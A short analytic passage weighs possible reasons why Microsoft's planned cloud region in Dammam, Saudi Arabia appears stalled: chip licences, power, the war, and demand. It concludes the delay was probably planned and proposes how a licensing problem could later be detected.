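A missing chip licence probably doesn't explain why the region is closed, since Microsoft could open it with ordinary servers. A power shortage also looks unlikely, given the equipment already in place, although Microsoft has not published how much electricity the grid can supply. The war is a more plausible cause, because the region is in Dammam, close to Bahrain, where drones disabled Amazon's sites. But Microsoft set its November opening date six months into the war, and Amazon was still planning to open a Saudi region. Weak demand also seems an unlikely cause, because rivals are expanding in the same market.

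Most likely, the region was not stalled, or was a few weeks late for ordinary technical reasons. The long gap after construction was mostly planned, since Microsoft had been targeting 2026 since December 2024. Evidence of a licensing problem would come after the opening. If the region is selling ordinary cloud services in mid-2027 but still has no B200s or GB300s, while Microsoft keeps adding them in the UAE, the most likely reason will be a missing licence. The main alternative would be a small Saudi budget, and Microsoft could settle the question by disclosing whether it had applied for a licence.
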